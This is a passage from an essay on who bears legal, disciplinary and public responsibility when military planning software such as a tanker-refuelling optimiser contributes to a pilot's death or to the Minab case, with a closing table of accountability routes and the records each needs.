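The invented plan described earlier has two tankers, four receivers and no reserve. An officer approves it because it burns the least fuel. Without any enemy involvement, one tanker fails to take off, a fighter over the sea can't refuel in time, and its pilot dies after ejecting.

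War crimes law doesn't apply because nobody attacked anyone. State responsibility would matter only if the plan harmed another country or its citizens, for instance if the fighter belonged to an ally. Agreements between the allies would usually settle such a claim.

The pilot's family could not sue the government, because *Feres v. United States* (1950) bars claims by service members and their families for injuries that arise from military service. They could try to sue a supplier, though the supplier could raise the *Boyle* defence. But the Air Force's own software unit took over Jigsaw, so there may be no company to sue over a program like that.

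That leaves discipline. If a regulation required a reserve tanker and the planner ignored it, the planner was derelict. If no such rule existed, investigators would have to ask whether leaving out the reserve was reasonable. Suppose flying the third tanker would have cost $100,000 and cut the chance of a missed refuelling by about nine percentage points. The flight would then have been worthwhile if a miss does more than about $1.1 million of damage on average. If losing a fighter costs $80 million, leaving aside the pilot's life, a miss would have to lead to a loss at least 1.4 per cent of the time. The plan may have been sensible, and the death bad luck, if the fighters had a runway nearby, but it probably wasn't sensible if they were far out over the sea.

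The planner may never have had those figures. The person who chose to count only fuel could have foreseen that the software would remove reserves, but may have assumed that planners would add them back. The planner may have assumed that the software had allowed for breakdowns. Each assumption is understandable, but together they would mean that nobody decided whether to risk the pilot.

The Air Force investigates serious accidents twice. Safety investigators promise witnesses confidentiality so that they will speak openly, and commanders can't use those statements to punish them. A separate accident investigation gathers evidence for legal and disciplinary purposes and normally produces a public report. If an approved plan caused harm, a planner could therefore admit to safety investigators to never checking the reserves, and the admission would not go to prosecutors. The Air Force could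 also change the objective function before anyone had decided who was to blame.

### A true gap and blame that nobody pursues

A true responsibility gap would remain even if investigators had every record and prosecutors were willing to act. Suppose a military tests a planning program thoroughly, trains its officers and keeps its data current, but the program still fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, and people die. Nobody is to blame for those deaths. Human staffs also make blameless mistakes, so such cases aren't unique to software.

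Software creates a new problem when it takes over a job and nobody takes over the duties that went with it. A human planner who left out the reserve tanker could be asked why and might deserve a reprimand, but a program can't deserve one. To avoid leaving nobody who could be at fault, the military can make a named person responsible for what the program ignores before anyone uses it.

Minab is a different case. On the public evidence, the blame is spread across many analysts, commanders and officials over several years, and some of them may have done too little wrong to deserve punishment. Blame is also hard to prove because the evidence is secret, and the government, which holds that evidence, has not publicly pursued the matter. These obstacles do not mean that nobody was at fault.

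In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish culpability, or who deserves blame, from public accountability, or whether officials explain their decisions to citizens. The Pentagon could provide public accountability for Minab by releasing its report, even if no court convicts anyone.

Each route needs different records, and some of them have to exist before anything goes wrong.

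| Route | What someone must show | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | What the approver knew | The screen as the approver saw it, and every warning they dismissed |
| Command responsibility | What the commander learned about subordinates' conduct, and did about it | Staff reports, audits of errors and the orders that followed |
| Military discipline | A specific duty and a failure to perform it | A dated list of who maintains each record, sets the objective and checks for missing reserves |
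| State responsibility | A breach by the state's forces | The target file, the intelligence available at the time and a published inquiry |
| Claim against a supplier | Who approved the faulty design and who knew about the fault | The specification, software version, test results and the supplier's written warnings |

For the tanker plan, the most useful record would be one line naming who decided that the software did not have to keep a reserve, and why. For Minab, the military presumably already has many of the records in the table. An investigator from outside the chain of command would need security clearance to read them and authority to publish at least the conclusions.
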